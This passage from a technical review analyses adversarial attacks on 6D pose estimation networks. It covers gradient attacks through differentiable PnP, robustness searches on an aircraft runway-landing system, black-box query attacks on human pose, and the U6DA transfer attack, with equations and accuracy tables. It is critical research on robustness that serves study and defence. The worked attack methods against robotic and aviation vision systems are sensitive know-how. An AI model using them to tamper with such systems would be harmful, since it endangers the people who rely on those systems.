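Wang and colleagues report overall averages of 99.21% on synthetic images and 96.29% on real ones. Both match the averages over the three smallest values of ε alone, so the easy cases do not inflate them.

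These figures count correct decisions over all frames and do not separate missed attacks from false alarms. The false-alarm rate matters for a system that runs continuously, because at 30 images a second, a rate of 0.5% means a false alarm about every seven seconds. They also trained and tested the detector on the same attack, and did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and tries to fool both it and the pose model. The detector only raises an alarm, and they leave correcting the pose to future work.

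An attacker using FGSM needs the model's weights and a way to alter its input frames. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, suggest that insiders or a compromised supplier could leak the weights, and that malware on the spacecraft's software bus could change images before they reach the network. They demonstrated a cruder attack, adding random noise to footage of a Mars landing until a crater detector stopped working. They also argue that an attacker who can send the spacecraft commands would more likely corrupt the model itself than make subtle changes to its input.

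### Does PnP make white-box attacks impossible?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a white-box attack on two-stage models is "impossible" because part of RANSAC-based PnP is non-differentiable, and they give this as a reason for using a transfer attack. This does not apply to GDR-Net, one of their three targets, whose learned Patch-PnP is differentiable. The claim is partly right for the other two. RANSAC counts inliers, and the count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker cannot usefully backpropagate through it, but can get around this in at least two ways.

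One is to stop before the solver. The attacker picks a wrong pose, projects the model's keypoints into the image with that pose, and uses the resulting positions cₖ* as targets for the network. For PVNet, which predicts directions instead of positions, the target at pixel p is

$$
v_k^*(p)=\frac{c_k^*-p}{\lVert c_k^*-p\rVert},
$$

which is PVNet's usual training target with the true keypoint replaced by a false one. The attacker then runs the iterated attack to bring the predicted directions closer to these targets. The loss involves only the network, so it doesn't matter whether the voting or PnP is differentiable. And because every target comes from the same wrong pose, the keypoint errors agree with one another, which is exactly the case that RANSAC handles badly.

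Moving the keypoints at the edge of a 102 mm object by less than one pixel is enough to make it look 3% farther away at one metre, an error three times the ADD limit. For a pixel 30 pixels from a keypoint, this changes the direction to the keypoint by less than two degrees. Moving all the predictions so precisely may still be difficult. Guo and colleagues' backdoor in PVNet shows that the later stages pass on consistent keypoint errors, but it worked through the training data, so it is only indirect evidence that a gradient attack could produce such errors.

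The other way is to replace the solver with a differentiable one. Chen, Parra and colleagues (2019) published such a solver, BPnP, in *End-to-End Learnable Geometric Vision by Backpropagating PnP Optimization*, more than two years before Zhang and colleagues made their claim. BPnP was built for training networks, but an attacker can use the same gradients.

BPnP does not differentiate the solver's individual steps. Let x be the list of detected keypoint coordinates, y the six pose numbers and o(x, y) the sum of squared reprojection errors. At the solution, o is at a minimum, so its derivative with respect to the pose is zero:

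$$
f(x,y)=\frac{\partial o}{\partial y}=0 .
$$

If the keypoints move slightly, the pose has to move in such a way that f stays zero. The implicit function theorem turns this condition into a derivative:

$$
\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=-\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.
$$

The formula uses only the final solution, not the solver's intermediate steps, and it works as long as the matrix in brackets is invertible. When the reprojection errors are small, it reduces to (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, the same matrix that converts keypoint errors into pose errors. Multiplying it by the network's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the final pose.

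Without this formula, an attacker could still estimate the derivative by moving each keypoint coordinate slightly in both directions and solving PnP again each time, as earlier work on differentiable RANSAC did. This takes 36 extra solutions for nine keypoints. It is slower and less exact than using the formula, but feasible.

BPnP is an imperfect substitute for the real solver because it uses RANSAC only to find a starting pose and then fits all the keypoints by least squares. Chen and colleagues chose this design because a robust solver would block the error signal from outliers and make training unstable. As a result, a perturbation that moves one keypoint far off may work against BPnP but fail against the target, whose RANSAC can discard that keypoint. The attacker therefore has to check each result against the real solver or favour keypoint errors that are consistent with one another.

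### Gradient search on a runway-landing system

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, Airbus, August 2026) used BPnP in this way on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from an image of the runway. In that system, a YOLOv8-Pose network finds the runway's four corners, and PnP then computes the position from them.

They first compared BPnP with OpenCV's standard iterative solver on 1,000 images. With the true corners, both had a median error of 2.2% of the distance, or about 70 metres. With the network's predicted corners, the standard solver's median error was 5.9% (201 metres) and BPnP's was 6.8% (238 metres).

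Theau and Ducoffe conclude that BPnP is an accurate substitute and that any failure of the gradient attack must come from the shape of the loss. The medians support this for typical images, but BPnP's *mean* error on predicted corners was 58.6%, which they attribute to severe outliers in the predictions. Attacks try to produce bad predictions, so BPnP may be least reliable during an attack.

They rotated the image to imitate the aircraft rolling, rather than changing pixels separately. The rotation was up to 2 degrees in the mildest test and up to 30 in the most extreme. A second set of tests also changed the contrast, by a factor of between 0.9 and 1.1 at the mildest and between 0.4 and 2.5 at the most extreme. An image "survived" if the worst position error a search found was within 1,000 metres, a generous limit about five times the median error without any perturbation.

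They ran three searches on 100 images:

- APGD is an iterated gradient attack. Here it followed the gradient of the position error with respect to the roll angle and contrast.
- Random search tried settings at random.
- GeoRobust uses no gradients. It assumes that the error is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change as the settings change. It divides the range of settings into boxes, tests a point in each, and keeps splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst case.

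APGD did no better than random search when only roll changed, and worse when roll and contrast both changed. GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit, and it cut the survival rate to nearly 0% in the most extreme tests of roll and contrast together. With roll limited to 10 degrees and contrast to 0.7–1.4, APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computation per image. In a test with up to 15 degrees of roll, GeoRobust ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten iterations.

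The system was most fragile near the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, GeoRobust could bring survival below 10% with a roll limit of 15 degrees, but farther away it needed a limit of about 30 degrees.

Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network missed the runway or found fewer than four corners, so their survival rates do not distinguish a missing position from a badly wrong one. A landing system can detect that it has no position, whereas a confident position that is a kilometre wrong is far more dangerous. The scoring rule also makes the error jump, which leaves a gradient search with no useful gradient to follow and breaks the smoothness that GeoRobust's convergence guarantee requires. GeoRobust is therefore better seen here as an effective way of finding failures than as formal certification, which would prove a bound on the pose error.

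Theau and Ducoffe searched over only one or two numbers, so their results don't show that gradient attacks on pose estimators fail. Random search does well with so few numbers, since 50 random angles between −15 and 15 degrees are on average only about 0.6 degrees apart. A gradient adds little, and it can lead the search into a local maximum when the error rises and falls several times over a large rotation.

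A pixel-level attack chooses hundreds of thousands of values, so knowing the right sign for each change is a huge advantage over changing them at random. Each value also changes only slightly, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. To get the gradient for the roll angle, Theau and Ducoffe had to compute the gradient for every pixel and then combine them into one number. A pixel-level attack would use those pixel gradients directly, but they left out this kind of attack because they wanted to study disturbances that could occur in flight. Their experiment therefore shows that gradients can pass through a PnP pipeline, but it does not test what an attacker could do with the pixel gradients.

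### Attacks that see only the answers

A query-based attack doesn't require a differentiable model, because it uses only the final output. Mroczek and Kepski published one in September 2026 in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*. It targets models that locate people's joints in video, not models that estimate the pose of rigid objects.

The attack compares the joints found in the original frame with those found in the altered frame. It scores the match with object keypoint similarity (OKS), which is 1 if all the joints coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The attacker doesn't need to know the true joint positions. For each frame, the attack works like this:

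1. Add strong random noise to the frame, so that the OKS is low.
2. Generate 30 random variations that keep the total amount of noise the same, and query the model with each.
3. Keep the variation with the lowest score, which combines the OKS for this frame with a small contribution from the previous one.
4. Take a small extra step to adjust the amount of noise, and repeat from step 2, for 15 rounds in total.

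The attack starts each new frame with the noise it found for the previous one, and it can make up to 902 queries per frame. At PVNet's speed of 25 images a second, 902 queries would take about 36 seconds, so an attacker could add noise to recorded footage this way but could not keep up with live video.

Mroczek and Kepski tested four models on part of Penn Action, a set of sports videos. Since joint positions are continuous, they report how far OKS fell instead of a success rate. The average fall ranged from 0.080 to 0.149. They also compared the attack with random noise, using the same number of queries and the same perturbation budget. For ResNet-50, OKS fell from 0.736 to 0.605 under the attack and to 0.692 with noise. For MobileNetV2, it fell from 0.693 to 0.544 under the attack and to 0.664 with noise. The attack lowered OKS three to five times as much as noise did on these two models.

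They also fed the joints to a second model that recognises actions, such as a particular sports movement, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 to 13.9 percentage points. The largest drop was for the small version of YOLO-Pose, but random noise alone accounted for 6.4 points of it. The perturbations were not especially subtle, since their reported signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of 8 or 9 grey levels per pixel value.

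Much of the loss of accuracy came from the separate detector that ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 rely on to find the person before estimating pose. When Mroczek and Kepski gave ResNet-50 the boxes detected in the clean frames, the fall in OKS shrank from 0.132 to 0.054. CDPN also crops the image around a detected object, so attacking its detector might be as effective.

The same search could work on a rigid object if the attacker replaced OKS with the ADD distance between the clean and altered poses, but it is hard to predict from these results how well. A person's joints can move separately, so every displaced joint lowers OKS. With a rigid object, PnP suppresses much of the keypoint error that doesn't resemble a change of pose, so a random search would have to find changes that shift the keypoints together, as a change of pose would.

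## The transfer attack through a segmentation network

Zhang and colleagues' transfer attack, U6DA (Unified 6D pose estimation Attack), relies on the fact that direct, keypoint and dense coordinate methods all have to find the object and its outline to get the pose right. Segmentation networks have to do this too, so a perturbation that misleads one about where an object is may also mislead a pose model.

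Zhang and colleagues call this a cross-task attack, but segmentation and pose estimation overlap a lot. PVNet, GDR-Net and CDPN all do some segmentation themselves, which makes the transfer less surprising.

### The attention map

The surrogate is a U-Net. Its first half condenses an image into a coarse grid of features, and its second half expands that grid into a label for every pixel. The narrowest point, between the two halves, is called the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues trained a U-Net on LINEMOD and used a method called Seg-Grad-CAM to map which parts of an image contribute most to its labels. They call the result an attention map, although it is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

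Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, derived Seg-Grad-CAM from Grad-CAM, a similar method for image classifiers. The map for a class c, such as "bench vise", is

$$
H^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}}y^c_{ij}.
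$$

- Aᵏ is the k-th feature map of a chosen layer, a grid of N numbers that record how strongly one filter responds at each position (u, v).
- yᶜᵢⱼ is the network's raw score for class c at output pixel (i, j).
- 𝓜 is the set of output pixels to explain. It can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image.
- wₖ is the average effect that a small increase in Aᵏ has on the total score in 𝓜. It is positive if the filter supports the class.
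- ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the places that count in favour of the class.

In tests on street scenes, Vinogradova and colleagues found maps from the bottleneck of a U-Net more informative than maps from layers near its output. Maps from the first layers mostly showed edges, and those from the last layers looked much like the output mask. They judged this by eye and left measurements to later work. In one example, the map for "sky" was brightest on a tree, perhaps because a tree helps to show where the sky begins. Since the map marks the evidence for a label, which may lie outside the object, moving the map is not quite equivalent to moving the object.

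### From the map to the perturbation

U6DA works like this:

1. Compute the attention map of the clean image.
2. Shift a copy of this map to another position. The shifted copy is the target.
3. Compute the attention map of the current image and its distance from the target.
4. Compute how each pixel value affects that distance, and combine the result with the gradients from earlier steps.
5. Change every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces the distance, staying within the budget.
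6. Repeat from step 3 until there have been five steps in total, then give the image to the pose model.

The distance in step 3 is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two maps. With H(I) for the map of the clean image I, and S for the shift, the attacker minimises

$$
L(I')=\sum_{i,j}\big|\,H(I')_{ij}-S(H(I))_{ij}\,\big|.
$$

For example, moving the single-row map (0, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) three places to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1), and the distance between the two rows is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. Because this distance is above zero from the start, U6DA, unlike some pose losses, does not begin with a zero gradient.

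The toy row also shows a weakness of this loss. If the attention moves one place towards the target, to (0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0), the distance is still 6, but if the attention disappears, the distance drops to 3. The loss therefore rewards erasing the old attention as much as creating attention at the new position, unless the attacker rescales the maps to a fixed total. ReLU adds to the problem because the map and its gradient are both zero wherever the weighted sum is negative, so the attacker gets no signal for raising the attention there. In five steps, U6DA may suppress the object's features more than it moves them.

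For the update, Zhang and colleagues use momentum, which smooths the direction of the steps. Their printed formula uses one symbol for two different quantities, so it is easier to start from the standard version, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), which Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, print with separate symbols. With the sign reversed because U6DA minimises its loss, it is

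$$
g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla L(I_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(I_t)\rVert_1},\qquad I_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{I,\varepsilon}\big(I_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).
$$

Here g is the running total of gradients, μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and α is the step size. When Zhang and colleagues write about minimising ADD, they mean minimising ADD accuracy.

With ε = 16 and five steps, each step is 16/5 = 3.2 grey levels. The sign function ignores the size of the gradient, so every pixel value ends up 3.2, 9.6 or 16 levels from where it started, unless its gradient is zero or the value reaches 0 or 255. This applies to the background as well as the object.

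### How far to shift the map

Zhang and colleagues chose a shift distance of 110 to 160, presumably in pixels. They ran their design tests on LINEMOD's bench vise, which is about 25 cm across, so its ADD limit is about 25 mm. With the camera from the earlier examples and the object one metre away, a sideways error of 14 pixels is enough to exceed that limit. The estimated position therefore has to move only about a tenth as far as the map for the pose to fail the test. If it moved as far as the map, it would be 19 to 28 cm off.

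The object should appear to move in the direction of the shift, but the map stays the same size whichever direction is chosen. The loss therefore never targets a change in apparent size, although an error of about 3.5 pixels in the bench vise's apparent size would be enough to fail the ADD test. An attack that stretched or shrank the map might need to disturb the network less. If the object is near the edge of the image, a shift toward that edge can push part of the map out of the frame. The target is then partly blank, and erasing attention lowers the loss even more.

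### Choosing the surrogate

PVNet was the victim in the design tests. Its ADD accuracy on clean images of the bench vise is 99.52%, and attacking the U-Net reduced it to 19.65%. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other segmentation networks (FPN, DeepLabV3 and U-Net++, a U-Net with denser connections) and every combination of the four.

| Surrogates attacked together | Strongest attack | Weakest attack | Average |
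|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16.27% (DeepLabV3) | 46.12% (U-Net++) | 27.56% |
| Two | 19.57% (DeepLabV3, U-Net++) | 26.06% (FPN, DeepLabV3) | 23.03% |
| Three | 14.92% (U-Net, FPN, U-Net++) | 36.82% (U-Net, DeepLabV3, U-Net++) | 25.14% |
| All four | 40.69% | 40.69% | 40.69% |

FPN alone reduced PVNet's accuracy to 28.19%. Adding more networks did not reliably strengthen the attack. DeepLabV3 was the strongest single surrogate, yet adding it to the best trio raised PVNet's accuracy from 14.92% to 40.69%. With roughly a thousand test images, the choice of images accounts for only two or three percentage points, so most of these differences are real for the networks tested. They may still depend on chance variation in each network's training, because there is only one result for each combination.

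Zhang and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where attacking several models at once usually improves transfer considerably. One possible reason is that the surrogates share one perturbation budget. If their gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the step follows the sum, and the network with the largest gradients can dominate. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) describes similar conflicts when one perturbation has to work on several tasks, and stacks perturbations in two stages to reduce these conflicts. More surrogates don't always help with classifiers either. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues computed attacks on one, three, five or seven networks, and the number seemed to make no difference to transfer.

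Zhang and colleagues chose the U-Net for their other experiments because of its speed. One step took 0.08 seconds on the U-Net and 3.24 seconds on DeepLabV3. At five steps per image, LINEMOD's roughly 15,600 images would take less than two hours with the U-Net and about 70 hours with DeepLabV3.

### Does shifting the attention explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues ran two other attacks on the same U-Net and tested the images on PVNet, again with the bench vise. PVNet's accuracy was 51.93% under ordinary MI-FGSM and 91.18% under dispersion reduction (DR), compared with 19.65% under U6DA.

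Lu and colleagues' DR attack needs no labels. It reduces the standard deviation of the features in one of the surrogate's middle layers, which is like lowering the contrast of a photograph. Lu and colleagues reason that a network's score for the right answer is high when its features line up with the weights for that answer, so flattening the features lowers the score, whatever the task. With ε = 16 and a public image classifier as the surrogate, they reduced the accuracy of Google's Cloud Vision service to 23% for image labels and 4.1% for reading words, on 100 images per dataset.

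Zhang and colleagues suggest that DR does badly on PVNet because pose estimation works differently from classification, detection and segmentation. PVNet's voting may be part of the reason. If flattening shrinks both components of a pixel's predicted direction by the same factor, the direction stays the same. A smaller mask would also do little harm, because the remaining pixels could still vote correctly.

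But DR's strength varies widely between experiments. With a VGG-16 surrogate, Lu and colleagues reduced a Faster R-CNN object detector's score on the VOC dataset to 2.8 (mean average precision, out of 100). *Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) also used ε = 16 and DR's default settings, but its Faster R-CNN's score on VOC fell only from 51.2 to 30.9. Lu and colleagues used 100 steps and found that the choice of layer matters, so a different setup might work better against PVNet than the one that produced the 91.18% result.

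The comparison with MI-FGSM is more informative because MI-FGSM takes the same kind of signed momentum steps as U6DA. The two differ mainly in their loss. MI-FGSM's loss favors any degradation of the segmentation, whereas U6DA's favors a displaced attention map. The gap of 32 percentage points suggests that targeting a displacement helps, which is consistent with how RANSAC tolerates scattered errors but is vulnerable to errors that all shift the same way.

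The result covers only one object and one victim model, and it doesn't show that the displacement itself caused the failures. A control attack could target a blank map, or one with the same values in random positions. If these targets worked as well as the shifted map, disrupting the features would be enough to cause the failures. The strongest test would be to shift the map left and check whether PVNet's estimated object also moves left. ADD accuracy cannot show this because it measures only whether the pose error is within a threshold.

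Some of the lost accuracy might also come from plain distortion. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that with ε = 16, an attack that accepts any wrong answer may succeed on many models simply because it damages the image, even if the models share no particular weakness. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of distortion by adding Gaussian noise at the same budget, which lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 51.2 to 44.7 and that of FCN, a segmentation network, from 70.3 to 64.2. These losses are small compared with U6DA's effect on PVNet. DR's weak result is also evidence against this explanation. If DR used the whole budget, it changed the image by a similar amount, yet PVNet still passed on 91.18% of images.

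Zeng and colleagues' own attack, CTA, gives further evidence about attention, although they tested it on classification, detection and segmentation, not pose estimation. They found that attention maps differ greatly between tasks, and argue that this is why attacks designed for one task often fail on others. Moving attention away from the area that matters for one task may move it to an area that matters for another. CTA therefore combines the attention maps of a classifier, a detector and a segmentation network, and trains a generator to shift attention to areas that receive little of it in all three.

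At ε = 16, CTA reduced FCN's score to 22.7, compared with 29.5 for the strongest combination of conventional transfer attacks and 50 for DR. At ε = 10 its lead was much smaller, and on Faster R-CNN it almost disappeared (31.1 against 31.4). Steering attention across tasks can help, but good conventional methods are nearly as effective. If Zeng and colleagues are right about attention maps, U6DA's success probably depends on how much pose estimation has in common with segmentation.

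### How much the attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues describe U6DA as a black-box attack, and the final attack uses neither the victim model's weights nor its outputs. But they trained the surrogate on LINEMOD, the dataset also used to train the victims, so its training images showed the same objects on the same cluttered desks, taken with the same camera. A real-world attacker would have to collect labelled images of the robot's objects, which may be feasible for products sold in shops but much harder for a factory's own parts.

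DR needs far less access to the target's data, since Lu and colleagues used public classifiers that had not been trained on it. Running DR on a U-Net trained on LINEMOD allows a fair comparison of the losses but hides this practical advantage. Researchers could test how much U6DA depends on shared data by training the surrogate on rendered images of the same objects, or on photographs taken in a different room with a different camera.

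Zhang and colleagues also compared surrogates by measuring PVNet's accuracy, which a real transfer attacker could not do. Without that feedback, an attacker might reasonably have combined all four networks and produced a much weaker attack than the U-Net alone. This casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, since even the weakest of the 15 choices reduced accuracy from 99.52% to 46.12%. The tests on other objects and other pose models are less open to this objection, because Zhang and colleagues had already chosen the settings using the bench vise and PVNet.

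### Why perturbations transfer

Klause and Bunzel (2025) report in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* that an early explanation for transfer was that perturbations line up with a model's weights, but later work found that this did not hold for models trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Most recent explanations also come from studies of classifiers. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that methods for improving transfer differ by task, so they may apply only partly to pose estimation.

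Gupta and colleagues first consider whether the attacker changes the pixels or a network's internal features. If two networks compute the same function but represent the image differently inside, a perturbation of the pixels harms both equally. A perturbation made for the first network's features generally does not, because the same numbers represent something different in the second network. If the second network's features are a random rotation of the first's in 512 dimensions, the perturbation has on average only about 3.5% as large an effect on the second network as on the first, and it is as likely to help as to harm.

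They checked this on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel perturbations worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they came from, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. U6DA is a pixel attack because it gives the victim a changed image, even though its loss uses an internal map of the surrogate. But the proof doesn't guarantee that U6DA transfers, because a segmentation network and a pose model compute different functions.

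Shared training data may narrow that gap. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent different features cannot all be at right angles, so changing one feature also changes others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks can exploit this interference. In small artificial networks, they varied how often the features of different classes appeared together in the training data. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features came in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When a pattern linked all the classes, the networks were forced into nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

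*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) links the same mechanism to transfer and tests the role of superposition in toy models and a ResNet-18. Stevinson and colleagues also found similar interference patterns in image classifiers they trained from different random starts. They say that superposition can by itself make a network vulnerable but may not be the only cause. If the mechanism applies here, a U-Net and PVNet both trained on LINEMOD would have learned the same correlations between objects and backgrounds. This would help U6DA and is another reason to expect weaker results from a surrogate trained on other images.

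Shared data does not guarantee transfer, though. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) covers networks that label, pixel by pixel, what has changed between two satellite images. Attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the network they were made on, but only 4.43% on average when moved to another network for the same task. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two networks with the same type of encoder. U6DA's much larger effect may be partly due to a stricter test, because a small displacement is enough for a pose to fail ADD.

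Using a surrogate with an architecture similar to the target's seems to help transfer under some conditions. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations learned on one ResNet transferred much better to other ResNets than to different designs. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports weak transfer between models of the same architecture when only one of them had robust training, and stronger transfer between robust models of different architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that surrogates trained to resist attacks produce perturbations that transfer better to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Architectural similarity also doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' ranking, in which U-Net++ was by far the weakest single surrogate even though it is the closest to U-Net in design. An attacker might therefore gain more by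 changing how the surrogate is trained than by changing its architecture.

Klause and Bunzel tried to predict transfer from how similarly two convolutional networks respond to the same images. The average similarity between networks was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The early layers were most alike, which fits Lu and colleagues' argument that vision models share low-level features. For some attacks, a simple model predicted the transfer rate with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data, so an attacker could not yet rely on the similarity score to choose a surrogate.

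Transfer may become easier as developers build more systems on the same public networks. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack the features of such a network without using any task's loss, and measure the damage across several tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets the attention layers of a vision transformer. This disrupted depth estimation, which depends on spatial relations between pixels. Classification was easier to disrupt by attacking the network's summary of the whole image. Pose estimation also depends on spatial relations, so the attention layers may be the better target there too. If a pose estimator used one of these public networks, an attacker could compute the perturbation on that network without training a surrogate on the robot's objects.

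## How far accuracy falls, by type of pose model

Zhang and colleagues chose U6DA's settings on the bench vise, then tested the attack on all 13 LINEMOD objects against one model from each class. At ε = 16, average ADD accuracy fell from 93.69% to 0.35% for GDR-Net, from 88.85% to 11.05% for CDPN, and from 85.34% to 18.60% for PVNet.

Before the attack, average accuracy for CDPN and PVNet was within about one percentage point of their developers' published figures, so these models were working properly. The settings also carried over well from the bench vise to the other 12 objects. PVNet's accuracy under attack was 19.65% on the bench vise and averaged 18.5% on the others.

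### Results by object

The table gives ADD accuracy in per cent, before and after the attack.

| Object | GDR-Net | CDPN | PVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driller | 97.72 → 0.00 | 92.37 → 0.13 | 96.53 → 0.19 |
| Bench vise | 97.96 → 3.98 | 96.80 → 37.21 | 99.52 → 19.65 |
| Iron | 98.06 → 0.51 | 95.61 → 34.72 | 98.47 → 41.47 |
| Average of 13 objects | 93.69 → 0.35 | 88.85 → 11.05 | 85.34 → 18.60 |

GDR-Net got every attacked image wrong for 11 of the 13 objects. The other two models' accuracy varied much more between objects. They were right on only one or two attacked images in a thousand for the driller, but on more than a third for the iron.

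Size explains some of this spread, because a larger object has a looser ADD limit. The ape's limit is about 10 mm, and CDPN met it on only 0.13% of the ape images and PVNet on only 4.09%. But the driller, the bench vise and the iron are all 25 to 28 cm across, so their limits are nearly the same.

The attack cut CDPN's accuracy from 99.53% to 5.63% on the egg box and from 98.75% to 6.51% on the glue bottle. Researchers normally score these symmetric objects with ADD-S, which forgives many rotation errors. If Zhang and colleagues did so, position errors probably caused most of these failures, which fits the suspicion that the attack disturbed CDPN's translation branch.

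ADD accuracy counts only whether each pose passes or fails, so GDR-Net's 0.35% does not show whether the failed poses were slightly or badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a few images in which the predicted box is visibly off the driller, but they do not report the size of the errors.

They also did not test random noise of the same size. Zeng and colleagues measured small losses with such noise on other tasks, which suggests that it would explain little of the drop.

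### Why GDR-Net fell furthest

The models' accuracy ranking under attack is the exact reverse of their ranking on clean images. Tuning the attack on PVNet is unlikely to have caused this, because it should have made the attack strongest against PVNet, which lost the least accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GDR-Net did worst because it outputs the pose directly. Citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that neural networks behave almost linearly, they infer that a small perturbation can push the pose far off when no solver follows the network. CDPN's middle position fits this explanation, because it computes rotation with a solver but regresses translation directly. But all three networks share this near-linear behaviour, including PVNet's, which predicts directions, so it cannot by itself explain why some did worse than others.

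Zhang and colleagues base their second explanation on pictures of the networks' intermediate predictions. Under attack, GDR-Net's masks of the visible object looked "relatively messy", whereas PVNet's masks and direction fields had mostly shifted, with slight deformation. They conclude that PVNet's intermediate predictions are more robust and that this might be why its poses are too. They did not measure the quality of GDR-Net's masks, and they show no such pictures for CDPN. Patch-PnP computes the pose from GDR-Net's correspondences and surface regions, not from the mask, so a messy mask may only be a symptom of another error.

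The weakness may be in Patch-PnP, which outputs the pose directly, or in the intermediate predictions it receives. Researchers could test this by computing poses from GDR-Net's correspondences for attacked images with ordinary PnP and RANSAC. If most of these poses passed, Patch-PnP would be the weak point. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about direct methods in general, because there is only one model per class and any other difference between the models could explain the result. GDR-Net and CDPN work on a crop around a detected object, while PVNet processes the whole image. If the detector also ran on the attacked images, bad crops could have worsened the results for both GDR-Net and CDPN, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which boxes they used. GDR-Net also isn't a typical direct method, since it predicts dense correspondences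 first, as CDPN does.

The ranking of the other two models also varies by object. Under attack, CDPN did better than PVNet on the bench vise, the camera and the lamp, and worse on the other ten objects. To establish a rule about classes of model, researchers would have to test several models from each class, ideally ones that share a feature-extracting network and differ only in the final stage.

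### How the budget affects accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also varied ε from 4 to 32 in steps of 4, testing PVNet on the bench vise. ADD accuracy dropped sharply between 4 and 16 and was almost zero above 20. Scores on the 5 cm, 5 degree test, the 2D projection test, and the overlap between the predicted and true masks followed the same pattern.

The 2D projection score is insensitive to depth, so with the bench vise one metre away, an error in depth alone would fail the test only if it exceeded roughly 10 cm. Above ε = 20, nearly every estimate therefore put the object visibly in the wrong place in the image, rotated it noticeably, or had a very large depth error.

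Zhang and colleagues suggest that people would not notice a change of 16 grey levels, but they did not test this with viewers, so "inconspicuous" is a safer description than "imperceptible". If every pixel value changed by the full 16 levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image distortion, would be about 24 decibels. Lossy compression usually aims for more than 30. U6DA changes many values by less than 16 levels, so its images should score somewhat better than 24. The change is easy to miss on a cluttered desk, but on a plain wall it probably looks like grain from a cheap camera.

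For many robots, it hardly matters whether the perturbation is visible, because nobody watches the frames live. It matters more if someone checks the footage after an accident, in which case results at smaller perturbation budgets become important.

### GDR-Net on partly hidden objects

Zhang and colleagues attacked GDR-Net on LINEMOD Occlusion with ε = 8 and ε = 16. They used two versions of the model, both trained on real photographs plus synthetic images. One version's synthetic images were made with Peng and colleagues' older method, and the other's with physically based rendering (PBR), which simulates how light travels through a scene to produce more realistic images. The table gives average ADD accuracy over eight objects.

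| Synthetic training images | Clean | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recipe | 47.39% | 24.89% | 9.57% |
| Physically based rendering | 56.15% | 17.28% | 5.44% |

PBR training raised clean accuracy by almost nine points but lowered accuracy under attack. At ε = 8, the PBR version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 53% for the version trained without PBR images. Training images that improve accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore may not help against an attack.

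At ε = 8, the older recipe was more robust on all eight objects. At ε = 16, the PBR version did better on the egg box (14.86% against 3.93%) and slightly better on the driller, and the two tied on the cat, so the older recipe was not "consistently" more robust, as Zhang and colleagues say it was. The comparison used only one trained network of each kind, so chance differences in training may account for part of the gap.

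GDR-Net stayed more accurate under attack on LINEMOD Occlusion than on LINEMOD, even though the images are harder. At ε = 16, its accuracy on the glue was 0.00% on LINEMOD but 27.19% on LINEMOD Occlusion with the older recipe. For the duck, the figures were 0.00% and 20.03%. One possible reason is that each LINEMOD Occlusion image shows several target objects. A perturbation that shifts attention away from one may do less harm to the others, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which object's attention map they shifted. The two experiments may also have used differently trained versions of GDR-Net.

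GDR-Net's 0.35% on LINEMOD doesn't hold in every setting. On LINEMOD Occlusion, the version trained with the older recipe kept 20% of its clean accuracy at ε = 16, nearly the same share as PVNet kept on LINEMOD (22%).

### Models that also measure depth

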